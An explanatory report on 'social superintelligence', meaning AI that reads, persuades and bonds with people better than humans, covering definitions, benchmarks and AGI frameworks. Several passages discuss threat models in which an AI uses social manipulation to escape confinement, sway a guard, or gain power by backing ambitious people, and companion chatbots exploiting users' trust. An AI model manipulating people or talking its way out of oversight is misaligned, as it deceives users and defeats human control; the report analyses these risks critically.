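# Social superintelligence: what it would mean for an AI to read, persuade and bond with people better than any human

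## Social intelligence and its place in thinking about AI risk

Social superintelligence is the idea of an artificial intelligence that is clearly better than the best humans at dealing with people. It covers reading people (working out what they think, feel and want, and what they will do next), persuading them, and bonding with them (winning their trust or attachment). The term has no settled definition or agreed originator. It combines two older ideas. Psychologists have written about social intelligence in humans for about a century, and philosophers and computer scientists were discussing superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, well before ChatGPT was released.

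### Social intelligence

In AI research, intelligence usually means success across tasks. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected dozens of definitions and summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a chess program has very little intelligence however well it plays, because it can only play chess. The definition depends only on what an agent can achieve, whatever goes on inside it, so an AI could count as socially intelligent without having feelings.

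Social intelligence is success at tasks that involve other people. In 1920, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike distinguished it from skill with ideas and skill with mechanisms. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Thorndike's definition, which was the ability to understand and manage people and to act wisely in human relationships. Marlowe, in 1986, added an understanding of one's own feelings and behaviour, and Albrecht, in 2006, emphasised getting along with others and gaining their cooperation. Daniel Goleman, the psychologist and journalist who popularised the term "emotional intelligence", divided social intelligence into social awareness, which is understanding what other people feel and think, and social facility, which is using that understanding to deal with them effectively.

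A person can probably be good at understanding social situations but bad at acting in them, or the reverse. A shy novelist may see why a dinner party is going wrong and have no idea how to rescue it. Zamani and colleagues built a test for AI models around a similar distinction, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. They took 200 threads, each with one reply that won a delta and one that did not. To measure understanding, they showed the test-taker the original post and a reply, and asked it to predict the poster's belief, emotion and intent in their next response, with four options for each. To measure action, they asked which of the two replies had won the delta.

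Three computer science students took a sample of the same test. The one who forecast beliefs best, at 85%, picked the winning reply 65% of the time. Another scored 75% on both. These scores are only weak evidence for Goleman's split, because the sample for winning replies had 20 threads, so the gap between 65% and 75% is two threads. The strongest AI model slightly beat the best student at picking the winning reply, but the best student was better at forecasting the poster's state of mind. Even the half of the test meant to capture action measures judgement, because it involves picking the better of two replies rather than writing one.

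Definitions of social intelligence also differ over whether it has to be benign. Thorndike's definition includes the word "wisely". The computer scientist Ana Paiva includes social responsibility in her definition of artificial social intelligence, along with perceiving social signals and establishing relationships, and argues that current AI systems give only an illusion of being social. A con artist who is superb at reading and influencing people would fail Paiva's definition and probably Thorndike's. But AI risk is concerned with systems that could use these skills as a con artist does, so the definition used here has to cover the skill without requiring good character.

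### Theory of mind

Reading another person depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the phrase in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They called it a "theory" because observers can't see mental states, so they have to infer them, and because they use them to predict what others will do.

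The best-known test is the Sally task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. A child watches a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket. Sally did not see the marble move, so she will act on her false belief that it is still where she left it. A child who points to the box has reported where the marble is, without separating what Sally believes from what the child knows. Most children begin to answer correctly at around age four.

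The test works because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble was, so the answer wouldn't show whether the child had considered what Sally believed. Harder versions ask about beliefs about other beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look. People reason this way all the time. A seller who bluffs about a rival offer has to keep track of what the buyer believes, including what the buyer believes about the seller. A teacher uses the same ability to help a pupil by finding where the pupil went wrong.

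### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Most research on AI uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force. For example, a woman who wants her elderly father to stop driving at night can try to persuade him honestly by showing him the optician's report and the fresh dents in the bumper, then letting him decide.

She could also tell him, falsely, that the police have started stopping every driver over seventy after dark. This is manipulation, which works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Or she could tell him that he will not see his grandchildren until he hands over the keys. This is coercion, because she is threatening to punish him for refusing rather than trying to change his opinion of his driving.

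Her aim is the same kind one in every case, so it cannot distinguish them. People do confuse aim with method. A passage in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* says that manipulation can be good if it serves good ends, and gives an example from Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, persuading people to drop bad habits or eat better. Whether that is manipulation depends on the method. A doctor who explains what smoking does to the lungs, for example, is not manipulating anyone.

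The line between honest persuasion and manipulation is blurred, since people often flatter a little or leave something out in ordinary conversation. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure how much people's opinions change, and that measurement alone can't distinguish good arguments from manipulation.

A persuader usually intends the other person to end up with a particular belief. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early survey of persuasive AI, drops that condition and counts as persuasion any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. The motivating case is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, which nobody at Google had wanted. The broad definition covers such cases and avoids having to settle whether an AI system intends anything.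 Its drawback is its breadth, since a faulty pocket calculator also alters its user's beliefs, and hardly anyone would call that persuasion.

### Bonding and one-sided attachment

For an AI, bonding means producing closeness, trust or attachment in a person, whether or not the AI feels anything in return. People formed one-sided attachments long before chatbots. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial" for the relationships audiences form with television and radio performers. A television host looks into the camera and chats as if to a friend. After a few years, a regular viewer knows the host's jokes and moods, and perhaps the names of the host's children, but the host does not know the viewer exists.

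A chatbot fits this description only partly, because it responds to what the user types, even if only the user becomes attached. *Artificial Influence* describes two early examples. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in Asia in 2014, had 660 million users by 2020. Its developers optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session, and their in-house study found an average of 23, compared with nine for text conversations between humans. Long sessions are a sign of engagement more than of affection, since people also spend hours on games they feel nothing for.

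The evidence of attachment is clearer with Replika, another companion chatbot. Researchers who studied its users in 2021 found that they began sharing intimate details fairly quickly, and one user described the chatbot as a "wife kind of thing". *Artificial Influence* takes such findings as a sign that readiness to trust a companion chatbot may not be uncommon. But the people studied had already chosen to use one, so the findings are weak evidence about people in general. The link to persuasion is more convincing, because whoever controls a chatbot can use a user's trust in it to promote a restaurant or a political candidate.

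### How social skill entered the debate about AI risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included social skill among six "cognitive superpowers" that would help a superintelligent AI if it wanted to take control of the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of the book, lists them as intelligence amplification (making itself or other systems smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

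Bostrom uses "social manipulation" to include modelling people's psychology, rhetoric and outright manipulation. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists its uses as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging desired courses of action. For example, an AI confined to an isolated computer might persuade one of its makers to connect it to the internet.

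To have Bostrom's social manipulation superpower, an AI needs only to be highly skilled compared with other agents, such as the people it is trying to influence. This is a much lower bar than the one he set for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, where an AI must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI can talk its way past a guard without being more persuasive than all of humanity combined. The reading group's summary mistakenly applies the higher bar to every superpower.

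Bostrom also warned against picturing a superintelligence as a very clever nerd with no social sense. He thought an early system might well be like that, but that one good enough at improving itself could then develop whatever social skills it lacked.

Benthall's critique goes after the self-improvement. Social manipulation, he argues, is partly a matter of prediction, and he analyses prediction with Bayes' rule:

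$$P(H|D) = \frac{P(D|H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a certain guard will open the door if someone appeals to his loneliness, and let $D$ be everything the AI has observed about him. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $H$ given $D$. The AI can do this calculation more accurately, until it is exact, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its starting guess, $P(H)$, by thinking harder, because it has no grounds for changing the guess until it learns something about the guard. To improve its predictions further, it needs better data, which has to come from people.

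It seems right that an AI could not become brilliant with people by rewriting itself in isolation, and this is a reason to doubt a sudden leap in social skill. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could gain such skill by learning from people. Today's language models learn from an enormous written record of people arguing, flirting, consoling and selling, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week.

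Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reversed Bostrom's order. In a post on X on 24 October 2023, US time, which the University of Birmingham reproduces, he wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He gave no argument or date, and did not say what the outcomes might be. Altman had an unusually good view of the technology, but also a commercial interest in how powerful it seemed.

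Part of the forecast has since been tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in typed conversations about British policy. The AI moved people's agreement 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. This is good evidence about typed arguments over policy, but it doesn't settle Altman's claim about which ability would come first.

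*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the more drastic forms of superhuman persuasion, which are hard to imagine, to an intelligent adult convincing a child to do something against the child's interest. The comparison conveys the size of the gap that worries people, but it does not establish that such a gap is possible between an AI and an adult. Small children know little and are used to doing what adults tell them, while an adult talking to an AI can end the conversation and call a friend.

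By October 2025, Altman's worry had shifted. According to the episode summary of his interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he was more concerned about accidental AI persuasion than about an intentional takeover. That concern is closer to the case of Lemoine and LaMDA than to Bostrom's scenario of an AI talking its way out of confinement.

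Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, made a starker prediction on X on 19 October 2026. He wrote that many people would be "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", and that he could be one of them. "One-shotted" is a gaming term for being beaten by a single attack. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) pointed out that Musk named no model and described no case of this happening. He might have meant that people would believe a misleading argument on the spot, or make a major decision they would otherwise have refused, or he might have been exaggerating.

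A month later Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Two days earlier an Anthropic researcher had announced a proof of it, worked out with the company's model Claude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objected that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, and neither he nor Musk mentioned persuasion.

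## What would count as social superintelligence

"Social superintelligence" has no settled definition, so anyone who uses the term has to say what they mean by it. It is also easy to confuse with a different idea with almost the same name.

### Markets and religions as superintelligence

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a December 2025 lecture, he gave markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities as examples (Columbia Data Science Institute, *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*). He considers such systems superintelligent because they "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own" (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*).

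One of Weyl's examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Workers received carefully chosen information about the whole production process and their place in it, which helped them get better at improving their own step without having to understand everything that went into a car. Weyl also puts great weight on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", every onlooker sees that the emperor is naked, but they only realise that the others see it too when a child laughs. The abstract of his Harvard talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (Berkman Klein Center), invites people to build on such systems, together with their machines, instead of building an AI that defeats them at everything.

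In this report, "social" means that an AI is good at dealing with people, whereas Weyl uses it to describe a superintelligence made of people and their relationships. A stock exchange is social in Weyl's sense because it combines the knowledge of millions of traders, but not in the sense used here, because it can't detect that a trader is lonely.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This argument probably wouldn't persuade Weyl, because he cares more about whether a system monitors itself and responds to new information than about whether it can do a task the way a human would. They disagree largely about what to call intelligent,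 and both could be right about what institutions can do.

In the same paper, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. A working definition for that field alone is that an AI is socially superintelligent if it can read, persuade and bond with people clearly better than the best humans can under stated conditions. Whether an AI qualifies depends on which ability is considered, which humans it is compared with, what the conditions are and how large a lead is enough.

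### Which ability

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out a framework of cognitive abilities for judging AI. It splits social cognition into social perception, theory of mind and social skills. Social perception is the interpretation of facial expressions, tone of voice and body language. Reading people, as the term is used here, is mostly social perception and theory of mind. The social skills include cooperation, negotiation and deception, and the last two overlap with persuasion. Bonding fits less neatly into the framework, since a person can negotiate well without making anyone feel close to them.

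Whether an AI counts as superhuman can depend on which ability is tested. The strongest model on the Reddit test by Zamani and colleagues beat humans at picking replies but did worse than them at forecasting states of mind, so someone could support either conclusion by reporting only one result.

A test can also measure something other than the ability it is named for. In the same data, the replies that changed people's minds were on average 56% longer than those that did not. Someone with no social sense could probably do better than chance by always picking the longer reply.

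Users' impressions are another source of confusion. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) asked people which abilities they associated with social intelligence in an AI. Their answers included understanding the situation and remembering things between sessions. Two participants rejected the idea that an AI could be socially intelligent because they thought social intelligence required genuine feeling. The study concludes that evaluations should separate what an AI reliably does from the social intelligence users see in it.

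This advice works well for reading people. A newspaper horoscope makes many readers feel understood, though its writer has never met them, so a user's feeling of being understood is poor evidence that an AI understands them. The advice works less well for bonding, where the user's feeling is the outcome. If a lonely man feels close to a chatbot, it has produced closeness whether or not it understands him.

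### Compared with whom

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question of which humans an AI should be compared with but leaves the detailed answer to others. It uses two rough standards. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a widely used scale that Morris and colleagues proposed for the levels between those standards. A "competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" AI the 90th and a "virtuoso" AI the 99th. A "superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. The word "skilled" matters because the median professional negotiator is presumably much better than the median adult, who may never have negotiated a major deal.

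Even in a tiny group, it can matter a lot which human an AI is compared with. The three students in Zamani and colleagues' study picked the winning reply 75%, 65% and 40% of the time, an average of 60%. An AI that scored 70% would beat the average student and lose to the best one. Similarly, in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead was 8.2 percentage points over randomly chosen online workers but 4.6 over elite debaters.

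The best chess players are easy to identify because they have ratings, but the people with the best social skills are much harder to find. Debaters have world championships, but there is no equivalent for friendship or for noticing that a colleague is about to resign. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as professionals, tournament winners or people whom others nominate as unusually perceptive. The strength of a claim that an AI has beaten the best humans depends on how close those stand-ins are to the best.

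An organised team is harder to beat than any of its members. A gang of fraudsters may have one member who researches the victim, another who writes the script and a third with a trustworthy voice. An AI might outperform each of them individually and still lose to the gang. The working definition compares AI with the best individuals, as Bostrom's did, because people mostly deal with one another one at a time. A claim that an AI can beat an organised team needs separate evidence.

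### Under what conditions

An AI's skill is only useful if the situation lets the AI apply it. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a far superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. A persuader limited to 500 typed words is in a similar position.

In the same post, the writer asks why their mother can get them to send flowers on Mother's Day when Claude can't. The writer can close the laptop on Claude without consequences but will have to face a disappointed mother, who also has decades of shared history to draw on. These advantages have little to do with eloquence. An AI could be a better talker than she is and still be worse at persuading her child, so evidence that an AI is more persuasive than strangers doesn't establish that it is more persuasive than friends and relatives.

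People also persuade each other by offering things. A car salesman can offer a test drive and an employer can offer a salary, but an AI has no money or status to give unless someone supplies it. A fair comparison would give the AI and its human rivals the same resources, because if only the AI had a budget for gifts, the results would reflect the gifts as well as its skill.

The medium matters because text hides a persuader's face and voice. This helps an AI that would sound odd on the telephone, and it removes much of a warm, attractive person's advantage. The length of the test matters too. Fifteen minutes is long enough to change someone's opinion of a tax, though the change may not last. It is hardly long enough to make a friend, so a test of bonding that ends after one session measures only first impressions.

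Finally, people may behave differently if they know they are dealing with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. Their result therefore concerns typed conversations between strangers, with a median length of 14 minutes, in which nobody disclosed whether the persuader was an AI. This claim is more cumbersome than "AI is superhuman at persuasion", but another experiment could contradict it.

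### By how much

"Clearly exceeds" needs a number, or at least a way of getting one. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a formula for the margin by which an AI beats groups of human experts working under identical constraints. For a family of $n$ tasks, it can be written as:

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $q_A$ is the AI's average score, $q_H$ is the experts' average score, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the AI's lead across tasks. The AI has a superhuman margin if $m$ reaches a chosen threshold, such as 2, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence that the lead is not due to chance.

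Suppose an AI beats the experts by an average of 5 points on 25 persuasion tasks, and $s$ is 10. The denominator is $10/5 = 2$, so $m$ is 2.5 and the AI passes. If a larger study with the same $s$ uses 400 tasks and finds a lead of only 1.25 points, the denominator is $10/20 = 0.5$ and $m$ is again 2.5. The formula is useful for measuring how confident one can be that there is a lead, but with enough tasks, an AI with a trivial lead will pass.

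The size of the AI's lead has to be measured separately, and a natural way is to compare it with the differences among humans. In the contest with expert persuaders, elite debaters were only 3.6 points ahead of random online workers, and the AI led the debaters by more than that. The AI's lead therefore looks clear under those conditions. But the small gap between the two human groups also suggests that years of competitive debating help rather little in a short typed conversation, so exceeding that gap is an undemanding standard.

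*Levels of superpersuasion* grades persuaders by what they can get people to do. Its levels run from subhuman, through an ordinary person and a charismatic leader, to "hypnotic" influence and finally complete control of someone's behaviour. An AI would meet the working definition of social superintelligence if it were reliably and substantially more persuasive than the most charismatic people alive, even if it couldn't completely control anyone.

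An AI might also be dangerous without being socially superintelligent. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, another LessWrong post, argues that a modest advantage could be enough to take power. An AI could support several ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress. The post's main evidence is that human dictators have seized whole countries with human skills. This doesn't show that a small advantage would be enough, since most people with such ambitions fail and luck may explain some of the successes. But it does give a reason not to treat social superintelligence as the point at which to start worrying.

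### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, from the online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all. The summary compares the three forms to the ways a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes.

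An AI that was more socially skilled than any human would clearly qualify. For example, it might work out from a few messages about holiday plans that a woman was going to leave her husband, when her closest friends had no idea. It is less clear whether an AI that wins only because it is fast would qualify. An AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human writing speed and message length, so one could argue that it had only been typing faster.

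Speed should count toward social superintelligence if it makes an AI more effective with the person it is talking to, provided that the stated conditions left the AI free to use it. Conversations happen in real time, and someone who talks to the faster persuader for fifteen minutes comes away more persuaded. That person is just as persuaded even if a slowed-down AI would have done no better than a human debater.

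Speed can also look like quality. If an AI could think 10,000 times as fast as a human, a ten-second pause between messages would give it more than a day of thinking time. A job applicant who could spend a day on every answer would seem brilliant, and the interviewer couldn't tell whether the applicant was thinking quickly or deeply.

Human limits restrict how much an AI can gain from speed. People can only read so fast, and they tend to trust someone after seeing how that person behaves over months, on good days and bad ones. An AI can't shorten those months by thinking faster, so speed is probably worth more in persuasion than in bonding.

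A thousand copies of an AI can talk to a thousand people at once, but that doesn't make any single conversation better. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar point about looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit faster.

Having many copies of an AI should count towards social superintelligence when it makes them more skilled in individual conversations, as well as extending their reach. The copies might pool what they learn about which arguments work on whom, so that each becomes more persuasive than any human. Or several might work together on a single person, as a gang of fraudsters does.

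This definition leaves out reach because a television station also has enormous reach, and calling it socially intelligent would make the term less useful. Enormous reach is still a good reason to worry about an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness when the aim is to influence a whole population.

### Hard cases

A recommender algorithm, such as the one that picks the next video on a social media site, may predict a user's clicks better than the user's best friend could. It does not qualify as socially superintelligent, because predicting one small piece of behaviour on one site falls far short of reading people. The ladder of Morris and colleagues would group it with the chess program Stockfish, as superhuman but narrow. Being unable to converse also leaves the algorithm few ways to persuade or befriend anyone, though this is not what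 disqualifies it, since an AI could in principle read people superbly by watching them in silence.

A million chatbots of average charm wouldn't count as social superintelligence if each handles its own conversations and learns nothing from the others. They could still swing an election or defraud many people. *Levels of superpersuasion* ranks "super-numerous" persuaders above the most charismatic humans, but it assumes that each one is already as persuasive as a great charismatic leader.

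A cult leader with a few devoted followers may help to set the human standard that an AI has to beat, but he may not set it very high. If he approached 10,000 people and won over 12, he failed with more than 99.8% of them. Much of a leader's hold may also come from circumstances. *Levels of superpersuasion* notes that Rasputin's influence over the Russian royal couple owed a lot to their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and a commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* attributes Charles Manson's hold over his followers to drugs and power games. Similarly, a companion chatbot with a dozen infatuated users among its millions does not qualify as socially superintelligent on that evidence. If it could inspire the same devotion in people chosen at random, it would have done something that no cult leader is known to have done.

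Some people are closer to their dog than to any human, but the dog isn't socially superintelligent, because it doesn't know what its owner believes and can persuade its owner of very little. Strong attachment can exist without much intelligence on one side, so a user's love for an AI doesn't prove that the AI is clever with people. A robot dog that people loved more than their closest friends would be superhuman only at bonding. Whether bonding should share a name with reading and persuasion depends on whether the three abilities belong together.

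Some AIs might excel only while passing as human. Such an AI counts as socially superintelligent, but only when people don't know it is an AI. Similarly, a con artist has real skill even if the charm may stop working once the victim learns about the criminal record. The condition may or may not matter much in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, so far, labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

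The last case is an AI that could out-persuade anyone but never tries. It qualifies because the definition concerns ability. But an AI that has never tried to persuade anyone has no record of success, so researchers would have to get it to try in an experiment. Until they did, calling it socially superintelligent would be a guess. A system can also influence people without trying, as LaMDA did with Blake Lemoine, and that influence would also count as evidence of its ability.

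### Judging a claim

Suppose a company advertises a companion app that "understands you better than your spouse does". Before believing it, a reader could ask:

- Which ability did the company measure? If it only asked users whether they felt understood, it has evidence about bonding and very little about reading.
- Who were the humans? Beating the average spouse is easier than beating an attentive one or an experienced therapist, and the humans need to have had the same information and as much reason to try.
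- What were the conditions? These include the medium, the length of the test, how well the people knew each other beforehand and whether users knew that they were dealing with an AI.
- How large was the lead, both compared with chance and compared with the differences between one human and another?
- Would the lead survive if the AI worked at human speed and dealt with one person? If it depends on speed, the company should say so. If it depends on numbers, the company has shown reach.
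- If the AI lost, had anyone made a serious attempt to get the best out of it?

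## How it differs from general superintelligence

A company with good answers to all those questions would have shown that its AI is exceptional with people, but not that it can design a bridge, which a general superintelligence could do. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), requires an intellect to do far better than people in "virtually all domains of interest".

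### Part, step or separate ability

Dealing with people is surely a domain of interest, so an AI that met Bostrom's definition would normally be socially superintelligent too. But the definition only covers "virtually" all domains, so an intellect could far surpass humans at everything from tax law to drug design, be mediocre at consoling the bereaved, and still qualify. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider instead describes a superintelligent AI as one that outsmarts humans in every way possible, and her first example is social skills.

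Social superintelligence does not imply general superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* excludes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, from its definition of superintelligence because AlphaFold is superhuman in only one domain. The same criterion would exclude an AI that was superhuman only at dealing with people.

That paper also requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. This standard makes sense for designing an aircraft, but ten thousand experts would not console a widow better than one sensible friend. The paper allows for such cases by counting the best result the group could achieve by any means, including through its best member. For much of social life, the standard is therefore probably the best single person, as in the working definition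 of social superintelligence.

Social superintelligence could also be a step towards general superintelligence, but the definitions don't make it a necessary one. Schneider argues that an AI could become superintelligent without ever matching the ordinary human pattern of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain. If intelligence had a single summit, every hiker would have to pass the three-quarter mark, but they could take different paths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a summit at all.

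### Uneven abilities

One objection to the linear model of intelligence, which ranks every mind on a single scale, is that someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Suppose an AI scores 95 for mathematics and 40 for handling people, while an ordinary adult scores 50 for both. With equal weights, the AI scores higher overall, at 67.5 to the adult's 50. If handling people makes up 90% of the total, the AI scores lower, at 45.5 to 50. The scores provide no basis for choosing one set of weights over another.

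Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Even within one domain, it may mix brilliant insights with mistakes that few humans would make. For example, a usually reliable image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People find this ridiculous, but optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from them that humans lack general intelligence.

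An AI might miss a joke that any ten-year-old would get and still be able to persuade a hostile committee. A single failure or success is therefore weak evidence of an AI's overall social skill.

Schneider uses a related term, "savant systems", for AIs that far exceed humans in some ways and have serious deficits in others. She includes chatbots, which can write ten pages in seconds but make things up, and whose designers would have to "dumb down" their strengths to make them match a normal human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many autistic people object to the older label "savant syndrome", from which the term seems to come. Schneider also suggests that AI may never outpace people in every respect, and could remain deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality. If it remained deficient in reasoning about emotions, AI could become superhuman at nearly everything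 else without becoming socially superintelligent.

There is some evidence on the other side. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats AI models as if they were people sitting an exam, with benchmarks as the exam papers. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise the pattern with a single general factor. To see how much of the variation in scores such a factor accounts for, Krakauer calculates:

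$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Each $\lambda$ is the amount of variation along one independent direction in the scores, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. For 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, $\lambda_1$ is 4.5 and all the $\lambda$s add up to 5, so the general factor accounts for 90% of the variation. In humans it usually accounts for 40 to 60%.

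This pattern seems to count against the idea that AI abilities are a jumble, but it arises partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, which makes all the scores rise together. The factor also weakened after September 2024, when companies began releasing models specialised for reasoning. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from a peak of 92% to 64%, although the later figure comes from only four models. None of the benchmarks Krakauer names was designed to measure skill with people, so the results don't show whether that skill improves along with the rest.

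### Social ability in frameworks for general AI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Position*, separates how well an AI performs from how broad its abilities are. Performance levels run from "emerging" to "superhuman". An AI is narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish are "superhuman narrow AI". A system that is both superhuman and general is an artificial superintelligence.

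Social superintelligence would be broader than superhuman narrow AI such as Stockfish. Stockfish only has to play chess, but a conversation can turn to any subject. To talk a farmer out of selling his land, an AI might need to understand soil, debt and the farmer's quarrel with his brother, as well as how to be charming.

Part of the trouble is that the framework has only two categories. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for this and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an AI has mastered. Their proposal appears in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Social superintelligence would presumably fall somewhere in the middle of such a scale, since it needs much more breadth than playing chess and much less than running a research institute.

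Anyone designing a framework for general AI also has to decide how much social ability counts. Morris and colleagues wanted any future test to include social intelligence and theory of mind, and they thought an AI needs an accurate model of its user to stay aligned with human aims. They also leaned towards testing persuasion, but hesitated because malicious people could use a public test to make their own systems more persuasive.

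*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives social ability much less weight. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides the abilities required into ten equally weighted areas taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. None of the ten is social. Theory of mind counts for 2% of the total, as a part of reasoning. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and carries it to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the AI has to say whether she is likely to know. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 0 out of 2 for theory of mind, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 2.

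The framework has no entries for persuasion or bonding. This omission makes some sense, because the framework borrows from tests of individual thinking, which don't usually measure the ability to make friends. But an AI could score 100% without being able to persuade anyone, and 98% without being able to tell what another person knows, so a high score is very weak evidence of social superintelligence.

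Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, moves social cognition up to one of ten main faculties and classes it as composite, meaning that it draws on several others, such as memory and reasoning. Persuasion has its own entry, with a note that it could be considered harmful depending on the context, but bonding is still missing. The framework is also some way from producing a social score, since it reports large gaps in the available tests of social cognition.

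Even with better tests, the framework would not measure whether an AI has better social skills than any human. It compares an AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In a sample of 1,000, an AI at the 99th percentile has beaten about 990 people, but the sample may not include a first-rate negotiator. According to the framework, no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

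*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the standard for AI. It describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities that evolution happened to favour, and proposes judging AI by how quickly it learns important new skills. That measure may suit chemistry, where an AI can do useful work that no human could attempt, but it suits social ability less well. Even if an AI learned to handle people in ways no human does, its success would still depend on how people responded.

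### Which would come first

The order in which an AI gains its abilities could affect how dangerous it is. Morris and colleagues give the example of an AI that becomes skilled in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. An AI that could talk people into plans before it could tell good plans from bad ones would pose a similar problem.

The best-known claim that social superintelligence will arrive before general superintelligence is Altman's forecast that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that 2025 had proved him right, and pointed to the dangers of "understanding" as a business model. But companies can make money from chatbots that seem understanding whether or not those chatbots persuade better than the best humans, so this is weak evidence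 for the forecast, and there are better arguments for early arrival.

Language models learn from a vast record of people talking to each other, which is a better reason to expect early skill at reading people than early skill at influencing them. A transcript of a sales pitch doesn't show what would have happened if the salesman had said something else. *From AGI to ASI* notes that watching others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions, even with plenty of data.

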